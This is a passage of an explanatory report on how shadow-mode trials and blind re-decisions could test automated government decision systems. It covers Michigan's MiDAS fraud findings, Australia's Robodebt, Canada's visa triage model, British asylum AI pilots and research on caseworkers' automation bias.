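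The harm from each wrongful referral is probably smaller than in Amsterdam, where it could lead to a home visit. The median delay for requests that caseworkers approved after a referral was one day, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The National Audit Office points out that claimants may also have to find extra evidence, and someone who needs an advance to buy food can't wait long.

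DWP could analyse only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP requires usable answers from at least 70 percent of claimants, and too few of those referred had answered the optional questions about the other characteristics. A shadow trial would lack the same data, so an agency that wants to predict unequal errors has to arrange to get it before the trial starts.

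The department concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The 2.9 figure and the ratios in the table apply only to the version in use up to March 2025.

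## Would a shadow trial have caught the false fraud findings in Michigan and Australia?

Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after three months, but Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer issue fraud findings for 22 months. The Australian government pursued supposed welfare debts for about four years under its Robodebt scheme. The Michigan and Australian systems applied fixed rules instead of learning from past cases. An agency can test rules in shadow mode too, but neither appears to have done so. Later official reviews contain most of the numbers needed to work out what such a trial would have found.

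### How MiDAS reached a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." According to the opinion, MiDAS searched for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed, and automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.

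If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional. The software could not assess intent. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency seized tax refunds and then wages.

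Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The agency had posted the questionnaire to her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread.

Many of the discrepancies weren't real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who claimed benefits for eight weeks and then worked for five would therefore appear to have worked the whole quarter.

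MiDAS also missed documents the agency already had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted newspaper investigation, describes a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job shortly before MiDAS started. MiDAS still accused him of fraud. Another claimant had faxed in his form, but the agency's scanning software stored it where MiDAS couldn't read it.

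### How many findings were wrong

By late 2016 the state had reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). That count is the source of the common statement that MiDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people. Dale (2023), the agency's director, also cited the 93 percent figure.

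The completed review found a lower error rate but many more errors. The table uses figures from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
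| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

These figures count cases, and some people had more than one. The cases sent to investigators may have differed from the start, so we can't conclude from the two reversal rates that investigators halved the errors. But the rates do show that having a person involved was not enough to prevent false fraud findings. According to the court, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the computer, so an employee who followed those rules would also have counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

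A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was owed the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid the claimant but that the claimant had not intended fraud. In others, it could not show that the claimant had worked in the weeks in question.

### How Robodebt calculated a false debt

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, divided it equally among the fortnights, and looked for fortnights in which this average exceeded the income the person had reported while on benefits. The department then invited the person to prove that the average was wrong, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

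Suppose a student earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, half the year. For the other 13, the student earns nothing, correctly reports this and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Tax records show $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, an income of $1,000 would reduce the payment by $400. By applying the average to the 13 fortnights on benefits, the computer would calculate a debt of $5,200 (13 × $400), although the student owes nothing.

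Students are a realistic example. The Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, so a tax year often combines months of study with months of work, as an expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the scheme points out on the policy site Austaxpolicy.

The scheme recovered more than $750 million, and The New Daily (2023) puts the number of people who wrongly paid at 381,000. The Royal Commission concluded that averaging did not calculate income as the law required and often gave inaccurate results. Australia has no error rate comparable to Michigan's, because the government cancelled every demand based wholly or partly on averaging and repaid the money.

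### Which errors an expert could have found

A shadow run of MiDAS would have stopped before reaching a fraud finding, because the system first needed the claimant to answer a questionnaire or miss the deadline, and in shadow mode nobody receives a questionnaire. The agency could still have counted every discrepancy as a provisional fraud finding, since MiDAS would have found fraud if the claimant didn't reply. For Robodebt, the equivalent is the debt calculated before anyone has had a chance to dispute it.

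| Error | Where | Could experts find it by deciding the case again? |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings spread evenly over time | Both | Yes, if they obtain pay records for each week or fortnight |
| Overpayment counted as fraud without evidence of intent | Michigan | Yes, if they decide the question of intent separately |
| Documents the software couldn't read | Michigan | Yes, if they can open the originals |
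| Letter or online notice never seen | Both | No, because nobody sends one |
| Questionnaire misunderstood | Michigan | No, because nobody fills it in |
| Silence counted as an admission | Both | Only in part: they can reject the rule but can't tell how many people it would catch |

If Michigan had asked the experts only whether the claimant was overpaid, they would have agreed with MiDAS in most of the cases that the state later reversed. To catch the false fraud findings, the state would also have had to ask them whether the evidence showed that the claimant intended to deceive the agency.

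### What thirty re-decisions would have shown

Experts need to re-decide only a few dozen cases to discover an error as common as Michigan's. If they had re-decided 30 randomly chosen provisional fraud findings, they would have found about 25 wrong, assuming the 85 percent error rate of the computer-only cases. That result would be compatible with a true error rate of 65 to 94 percent. The range is wide, but even its low end is far above any rate an agency could accept.

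If the error rate had been 44 percent, as it was in the cases that investigators had handled, the experts would have found about 13 cases wrong, and the interval around their estimated error rate would have been 25 to 63 percent. The chance of four or fewer errors in such a sample would have been about one in 3,000.

Both rates come from real findings, some of which were wrong only because a letter went unanswered. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) makes it possible to exclude those findings, at least for cases with staff involvement. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 such cases and reversed 47.5 percent.

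| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Would a shadow trial have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | Yes |
| New facts after the agency reached the claimant | 15% | Only if experts contacted claimants |
| Information that arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Probably not |
| No overpayment at all | 5% | Yes |
| Case sent back by the appeals office | 0.5% | Unclear |

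Averaging and missing overpayments account for 77 percent of the reversals, or about 37 percent of all the cases reviewed. Experts who detected only these two problems would still have found about 11 errors in 30 files. The provisional findings in a shadow trial would probably have had a higher error rate, because they would have included people who later cleared themselves by answering the questionnaire.

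This depends on the experts gathering facts. An expert who only checked the computer's arithmetic in the Australian example would confirm that $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000 and approve a false debt. To find the error, the expert needs payslips or a fortnightly breakdown from the employer. Asking an employer for payroll records affects a claimant much less than a fraud questionnaire does, and the agency could also request records for unflagged claims so that its requests don't reveal whom the system suspects.

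Some employers won't answer, as Michigan found when it asked for weekly wages during its review. Suppose they had replied for only 20 of the 30 files, and 8 of those 20 findings were wrong. The error rate would be 27 percent if all 10 unresolved findings were right and 60 percent if they were all wrong, so MiDAS would fail either way. The reviewers in 2017 instead reversed averaging cases unless an employer supplied the weekly figures. This was fair to claimants, who shouldn't have to disprove an accusation of fraud, but it means some of the reversals may have involved real overpayments.

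Australia could have run this comparison with little extra work. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and contacted recipients and employers, according to the Royal Commission extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department could have run the averaging program on a few hundred of those files and compared its debts with the officers' results. If officers had picked the files most likely to contain a debt, averaging would have looked more accurate on them than on the wider population, but the false debts of people with uneven earnings should still have been obvious.

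Michigan's staff would have been a less reliable comparison if they had already been spreading wages across a quarter or using the new decision rules, because they would have made the same mistakes as MiDAS.

### Errors that begin when the letter goes out

In 2015 the department tested Robodebt on 1,000 people in a live pilot rather than a shadow trial, and 58 percent of those who received a debt letter did not respond. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that an official wrote in an email that people who chose not to make contact "are satisfied with the information in the letter", so the department would calculate their debts. He told the Royal Commission that people could have had other reasons for not responding, including never receiving the letter.

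A shadow trial would have measured how often the calculation was wrong, but it could not have shown that 58 percent of people would not reply to the letters. An agency needs both figures to predict false debts. Suppose 60 of every 100 calculated debts are wrong, everyone who replies gets a correct result, and people with false debts are as likely to reply as anyone else. If 58 percent don't reply, about 35 of every 100 letters end in a false debt, compared with 12 if 20 percent don't reply.

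In practice, people who have moved, are ill or can't follow an official letter are less likely to reply, and they may also be more likely to have had irregular work. Those who do reply might not be able to prove what they earned, since Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year and few people keep payslips that long.

Kristen Mendyk, another of the Michigan plaintiffs, had both kinds of problem. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and an expert could have asked what evidence there was of intent. No expert could have known from the file that the agency would mail its questionnaire and notices to an address she had left. The state took nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. (She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so her case isn't a clear example of a false finding.)

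The wording of the questionnaire could also have affected the number of fraud findings. A consulting firm had advised Michigan to state clearly that the form concerned fraud and to include the facts behind the suspicion. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the old warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. In an earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that some of the accused never received a questionnaire at all.

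An agency can test much of this separately. It can ask former claimants to fill in a draft form and explain what they think it means. In a live pilot that takes no money from anyone, it can phone a random sample of the people who don't reply. Fifty calls to the majority who didn't reply in Australia's pilot would have been better evidence than an official's guess about whether they were satisfied.

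### Would the agencies have acted on a bad result?

Both agencies ignored warnings for a long time, so they might have ignored a failed trial too. In Michigan, the consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's proposed decisions, but the agency automated them. One of the agency's lawyers testified that his advice against the fraud decision rules "went unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Judges hearing appeals identified faults in MiDAS from April 2014, but the automatic findings continued for another 16 months.

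The same ruling also contains the best reason to think a trial would have helped. The agency's director switched off the automatic findings around August 2015 because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month she was still disputing the federal government's view that such findings were illegal. She had acted because of evidence about errors rather than legal objections, and a shadow trial could have produced that evidence before October 2013.

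A trial would have had less chance of stopping Robodebt, because officials who kept legal advice from Cabinet could presumably have kept a bad test result from it too. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it ran for two more years.

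The department was also under pressure to save money. A former manager told the Royal Commission that, despite known problems with the technology, "it wasn't really an option at the time to not deliver". Staff had complained as early as 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, but the practice continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

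A good trial result also could not have made averaging lawful. The law required income to be worked out for the fortnights in which the person earned it, and an annual average doesn't show how much they earned in each one. This is true even for someone with steady earnings, whose average is close to the truth and whose calculated debt may be right. An agency therefore needs a lawyer to approve the rule as well as experts to count its errors.

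An agency will find it harder to ignore a trial if someone outside the agency sees the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments give the finance ministry the data and assumptions behind similar measures, that independent experts be able to examine the rules of automated systems, and that the government consider a body to audit those systems. It also asked for "specific testing" to keep recipients at the forefront of new programmes. None of its recommendations requires a parallel run with blind re-decisions, which would have exposed the false debts without sending anyone a letter.

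No American state appears to have published a parallel test of an unemployment-fraud model in 2025 or 2026. Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million. The Colorado experiment with AI-drafted questions did not test fraud detection. Claimants and researchers therefore have no public trial they can use to judge whether the fraud models states use now are much more accurate than MiDAS was.

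## What have tests in immigration systems shown?

Canada has published results from checks on a model that sorts visitor visas, and Britain has published results from pilots of two AI tools for asylum claims. Each country used part of the shadow-mode method, but neither ran a full trial.

### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Visitors to Canada must be eligible, which includes convincing a caseworker that they will leave on time, and admissible, which covers matters such as security, crime and health. In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using models to sort online applications from China and India. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the process, based on interviews with officials.

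The system first applies "officer rules", which experienced visa officers wrote. These pick out applications that need a full review, for example because of a possible criminal record or because a child travelling alone needs a consent letter. A machine-learning model then sorts the remaining applications into three tiers. The system automatically approves eligibility for Tier 1, the simplest applications, which might include one from a returning visitor with a good travel history. Caseworkers decide eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3. In every tier, a caseworker checks admissibility and makes the final decision, so the system cannot refuse anyone.

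The model is a decision tree, which sorts each application using a series of if-then questions. The National Research Council, a government body that reviewed it, recommended trying more complex methods. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. IRCC told Parliament that the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87 percent faster, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

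### The daily blind check

Every day, 10 percent of Tier 1 applications go to caseworkers who don't know that the model has approved them. They assess eligibility in full, and IRCC compares their decisions with the model's. Nalbandian reports 99 percent agreement from the launch until February 19, 2020.

For these applications, the check works much like a shadow-mode trial, because a full human review replaces the automatic approval. The check is also part of the working system, so it can pick up changes in the caseload that a one-off trial would miss.

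The model has approved every application in the sample, so a caseworker can disagree with it only by refusing one. The check therefore measures possible wrongful approvals. At 99 percent agreement, 100,000 Tier 1 approvals would include about 1,000 that a caseworker would have refused. Most of those approvals would probably stand, because IRCC tells caseworkers not to reconsider eligibility in Tier 1 unless the admissibility check or the passport reveals a problem.

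As with any raw agreement figure, 99 percent means less if caseworkers approve nearly all applications anyway.

The number of files checked also matters. If caseworkers checked 20 files a day and the true disagreement rate rose from 1 to 5 percent, they would still find no disagreements on about 36 percent of days. Over 400 files, the expected number of disagreements would rise from 4 to 20, which would be hard to miss. IRCC therefore needs to pool the daily results before judging whether the model has become less reliable.

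The model is judged against a single caseworker's decision, which may be wrong. IRCC also tracks misconduct by visitors after they arrive. This could reveal approvals that both the model and a caseworker got wrong, but not wrongful refusals, because people refused a visa never arrive.

The 99 percent figure is also old because it covers the first models for China and India, which IRCC updated in January 2022, when it added a third model for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026). The department told Parliament that year that "a certain percentage" of automatic approvals still went to full human review. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes routine checks of whether the tools' results match those of full human review, but gives no agreement rate.

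No newer rate appears to be public. The Open Government Portal lists an impact assessment, released on November 12, 2025, for a model that helps decide eligibility for study permit extensions. Immigration News Canada reports that the system will approve routine eligibility requirements, and that an extension takes 162 days on average. These details don't show how often the model is wrong.

### Does a harder tier make refusal more likely?

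The blind check covers only Tier 1, so it cannot find simple applications that the system wrongly sent for full review. At the least, those applicants wait longer. In December 2023, an official from Canada's Auditor General's office told Parliament that a similar IRCC tool for permanent residence had sped up only the applications that met its criteria (openparliament.ca, 2023). IRCC had planned to move the freed-up staff to other applications, but had not yet done so.

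More seriously, caseworkers may refuse some people because the model did not approve them. Das and colleagues report that, according to the department's impact assessment, caseworkers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. But caseworkers must know which eligibility decisions they are supposed to leave alone, so they could infer that most of the other files did not qualify for automatic approval.

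If half of all applications reached Tier 1, caseworkers would assess eligibility for 55 of every 100, with 50 from outside Tier 1 and 5 from the blind check. A caseworker who assumed the model had not approved a given file would be right 91 percent of the time.

IRCC trains caseworkers not to refuse an application because it wasn't automatically approved. For its work-permit tools, which use only rules written by staff, IRCC (2023) says it tells caseworkers in the user manual that the sorting groups give "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". IRCC has not published a measurement of the training's effect.

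Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a legal commentary based partly on government records, suggests that knowing an application's tier might sway a caseworker. It also publishes approval rates by tier up to January 2020. Those rates can't show whether knowing the tier has this effect, because caseworkers would probably refuse more of the complex applications even without knowing the tiers.

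IRCC could test this by hiding the system's tier from caseworkers for a random half of the Tier 2 and Tier 3 applications, then comparing refusal rates between the two halves. It would need about 2,900 applications in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 23 percent. It would also have to mix in enough Tier 1 files that caseworkers couldn't guess the hidden tier.

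The government's impact assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model automates only positive decisions. That reasoning holds only if applicants who are not approved automatically are no worse off. Das and colleagues found little detail in the assessment about how automated sorting affects outcomes. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who are refused or delayed often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case.

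Since 2023, IRCC has also used its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to find patterns in confirmed cases of misuse, such as fraudulent documents, and to identify new applications that may need extra verification. IRCC says the caseworkers who decide those applications do not receive the tool's outputs directly, but applicants may still face more checks because of them. The tool learns only from misuse that staff have already discovered, which is another case of selective labels.

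### The British asylum pilots

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two tools in 2024. One uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the government's information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries and summarises the relevant parts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

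| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Logged cases, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Evidence on accuracy | Specialists reviewed every summary | Users reported their confidence |

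These were live pilots with control groups working at the same time. For the interview summaries, the 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that reviews took about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. Caseworkers logged their own cases, so the times may be inaccurate. The Home Office chose offices that were available and does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. If the caseworkers using the tool were already faster, some of the saving would not be due to the AI.

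The Home Office used Calibre, its quality-assurance tool, to review a sample of decisions from each group. A similar share passed in both groups, and the reviewers did not attribute any failure to the AI. The evaluation does not give the sample size.

Even a review of all 429 logged cases could have missed a considerable decline. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives Calibre results for the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots. Across the main asylum offices, 51 percent of sampled decisions were satisfactory, 42 percent were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 7 percent were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome.

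If the comparison group had matched those figures, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points for satisfactory decisions and 6 points for wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions could have nearly doubled without this being clear from the pilot's results. The real sample was presumably smaller than 429, so the margins would be wider.

Calibre scores are also an uncertain reference standard. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54 percent of decisions were satisfactory. The Home Office reported 62 percent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. Tuckett treats this check as one limited exercise, but its result is so far from 7 percent that the measured error rate may depend heavily on who does the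 checking.

### The summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before it reached a caseworker. They judged 9 percent of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled the claims behind those summaries without the tool.

This screening resembles a shadow stage, because the model processed real interviews and experts judged its output before anyone used it. It gave the Home Office its only direct measure of how often the summaries were faulty. But the finding that decision quality was unchanged applies only to summaries that specialists had approved, so it doesn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty one.

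If the tool performed the same way in ordinary use without screening, caseworkers would receive about 90 faulty summaries per 1,000 claims. If one in five of those led to a wrong decision that the caseworker would otherwise have got right, that would add 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims to the roughly 70 expected at the 7 percent error rate. The pilot would have been too small to detect an increase of that size even if caseworkers had received the faulty summaries.

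Removing the faulty summaries may also have exaggerated the time saving. Long or confused interviews take longer to read and are probably harder to summarise. If specialists removed such cases from the test group, similar ones remained in the comparison group. Suppose these interviews take 120 minutes to review and make up 9 percent of the comparison group's cases. Without them, that group's average would fall from 72 minutes to about 67, and the saving from 23 minutes to about 18. The 23 minutes also leaves out the time specialists spent checking summaries, which the Home Office would have to subtract from the saving if it kept the screening.

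The 9 percent figure has weaknesses. The evaluation doesn't define an inaccurate summary, so a wrong date could count the same as a missing account of torture. Omissions are also easy to miss, because the specialist has to know the transcript well to notice them. When senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' performance in the year to March 2025, only 28 percent of the checks on decisions were satisfactory, according to Tuckett's figures. Those checks did not concern AI summaries, but the result is a reason to have a second person independently review a sample.

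The pilot also did not measure how often caseworkers miss or misremember facts when they read a transcript unaided, so we cannot tell whether a 9 percent fault rate is worse than normal practice. The Home Office could find out by having caseworkers summarise old interviews and asking specialists to mark those summaries alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which. It could then give the rejected AI summaries to other caseworkers in a sandbox trial and see how many noticed the faults, with no risk to asylum seekers.

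The pilot's evidence on whether the summaries influenced decisions comes from 11 interviews, in which no caseworker thought they had. This is weak evidence, because people subject to automation bias may not notice it. Of the 26 people who answered the user survey after the first phase, 23 percent (about six) were not fully confident in the summaries. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office left their answers out.

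No experts checked the policy-search tool's accuracy. In a survey with 39 responses, 79 percent of respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy documents accurately, and 5 percent were not. Confidence is a poor substitute for checking the tool's output against the documents, especially for new caseworkers, who are the least likely to know what the tool has left out.

By the summer of 2025, the search tool was available in all the asylum offices, and Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. In the inspectorate's survey of 252 caseworkers, 138 gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant. About half agreed and 15 percent disagreed. Most users had tried the search tool, but some had used other AI tools, so the answers are not only about the search tool.

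### The rollout and the legal dispute

The Home Office argues that the tools save time on long documents and do not replace any part of the decision. Caseworkers cannot decide a claim using either tool alone, and those using the search tool must open the full policy document. The department acknowledged that the pilots were small. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy from the start, and evaluating the tools fully after deployment.

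*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the policy search was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the interview summaries in April 2026. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that opposes the current use of the tools. According to the briefing, caseworkers do not have to check the outputs against the original documents, and the only oversight mechanism is a feedback inbox. The inbox will miss errors that nobody notices, which are the ones most likely to harm an applicant.

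The main legal criticism comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), an opinion by three barristers. They argue that both tools write new text and may therefore omit facts that the caseworker is legally required to consider. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made them harder to verify. The barristers believe a proper quality test would measure whether the tools correctly identified the material facts of a claim.

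They also rely on the *Tameside* duty, which requires a public body to make reasonable enquiries before it acts. They consider the duty especially demanding here because a wrong refusal could return someone to torture or persecution. The Home Office would risk breaching the duty if it did not assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and the alternatives to using AI.

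The barristers also think asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is being used in their case and to see its output. Their argument is strongest for the interview summaries, because applicants are well placed to correct an account of what they said, a point made in a passage quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Showing applicants the summaries would also give the Home Office a source of error reports that its pilots lacked, although people without a lawyer or a good interpreter might miss mistakes.

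The opinion is a commissioned legal argument rather than a court judgment, and it does not show that the tools have caused a wrong decision. But its criticism of the testing is well founded, because the Home Office has published evidence that vetted summaries save time, while ordinary use appears to involve unvetted ones. Alsherif and Deen want the department to suspend both tools immediately, publish its full data protection and equality assessments, and consult civil society before any future use of AI in the asylum system. The Home Office says it has completed the equality assessments, but it has not released them.

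Outsiders still don't know how many decisions the reviewers sampled or what was wrong with the summaries that specialists removed, and those details may stay secret. On June 8, 2026, Britain's information regulator decided that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots, under exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information provided in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). By then, the summaries had been in general use for about two months.

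## Does a shadow trial predict how caseworkers decide once they see the output?

A shadow-mode trial produces two error rates, one for the AI alone and one for caseworkers alone. In most deployments, a caseworker reads the AI's output and then decides. The trial doesn't measure how often those decisions are wrong, because no caseworker in it saw the AI's output before deciding.

### The range that two error rates allow

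Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 percent of claims, caseworkers are wrong on 12 percent, and their errors are independent. Each claim can only be approved or denied.

| Working separately | Share of claims | Decision once the caseworker sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 79.2% | Right |
| Only the AI wrong | 8.8% | Wrong if the caseworker accepts the output |
| Only the caseworker wrong | 10.8% | Wrong if the caseworker rejects the output |
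| Both wrong | 1.2% | Wrong |

Final decisions would be wrong on 1.2 percent of claims if every disagreement between the caseworker and the AI were settled correctly, and on 20.8 percent (1.2 + 8.8 + 10.8) if every disagreement were settled wrongly. The shadow results are therefore compatible with anything from a tenth as many errors as the caseworkers make now to over 70 percent more.

In practice, the AI and the caseworkers will share some errors. If both were wrong on the same 5 percent of claims, the range would run from 5 to 17 percent. A shadow trial can supply this range if its blind re-decisions include claims where the two agreed.

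To find where in the range the pair will fall, the agency needs to know how often caseworkers accept a right output when they would have been wrong, and how often they accept a wrong output when they would have been right. Suppose they accept 70 percent of the outputs they disagree with, whether right or wrong. The pair's error rate is then 1.2 + 0.7 × 8.8 + 0.3 × 10.8, or 10.6 percent. If they accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate, the result is between 10 and 12 percent whatever that rate is. To do better than the AI alone, caseworkers have to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. If they accepted 70 percent of the right outputs they disagreed with and only 30 percent of the wrong ones, the error rate would fall to 7.1 percent.

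Experiments in many fields suggest that people are not very good at this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found the same pattern, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. In the example, this would put the pair between 10 and 12 percent.

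Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to what would happen in any one benefits office. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of how the AI performed alone, which is what a shadow trial measures.

### Accepting wrong outputs and ignoring right ones

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias, omission errors and commission errors. A caseworker makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. The opposite fault is under-reliance, where a caseworker disregards a correct output. Some people do this after seeing a system make mistakes, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion.

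A test can measure automation bias only if caseworkers see some wrong outputs, and the British asylum pilots had removed the faulty summaries that specialists found. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) deliberately included wrong outputs. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. The questions were based on mistakes that government auditors often find. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

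| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | 27 points |

Caseworkers' accuracy gains level off once the chatbot is right about 80 percent of the time, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent correctly. If an agency improved its model from 90 to 98 percent accuracy, a shadow trial would show the whole improvement, but staff decisions might improve little.

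Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. About 75 percent of the control group answered these correctly, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison rests on only four easy questions. But it shows that caseworkers can give up correct answers they would have reached unaided. A shadow trial would count those answers as correct, because caseworkers in it don't see the suggestions.

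The experiment also gives a rough estimate of both acceptance rates. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for some participants, the control group was right 38 percent of the time. A right suggestion raised accuracy from 38 to 73 percent, correcting a little over half of the answers that would have been wrong. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 38 percent by 18 points, changing nearly half of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones. At those rates, the caseworkers and AI in the opening example would together be wrong on about 10.1 percent of claims, which is better than the caseworkers' 12 percent but no better than the AI alone.

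The control group answered 38 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 49 percent overall, which also suggests that people and models tend to get the same questions wrong. The caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's quality. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it was came to 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

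These participants advise applicants and do not decide claims, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Government caseworkers know their own programme's rules better and might reject more of the wrong suggestions. The test was also easier than real use in some ways, because participants did not have to write prompts and the researchers had picked the most helpful of the correct suggestions.

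Experienced staff with their own sources of information can catch many errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model introduced in 2016 gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Among reports displayed with scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest.

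Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a report labelled highest-risk. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake. They were therefore less likely to investigate when the label was wrong, but still did so in most cases. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a family with a lower score can still need one.

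The hotline staff could look up the correct information in the original records, and they had learned the job before the model was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. A shadow trial run with today's staff can't test that either.

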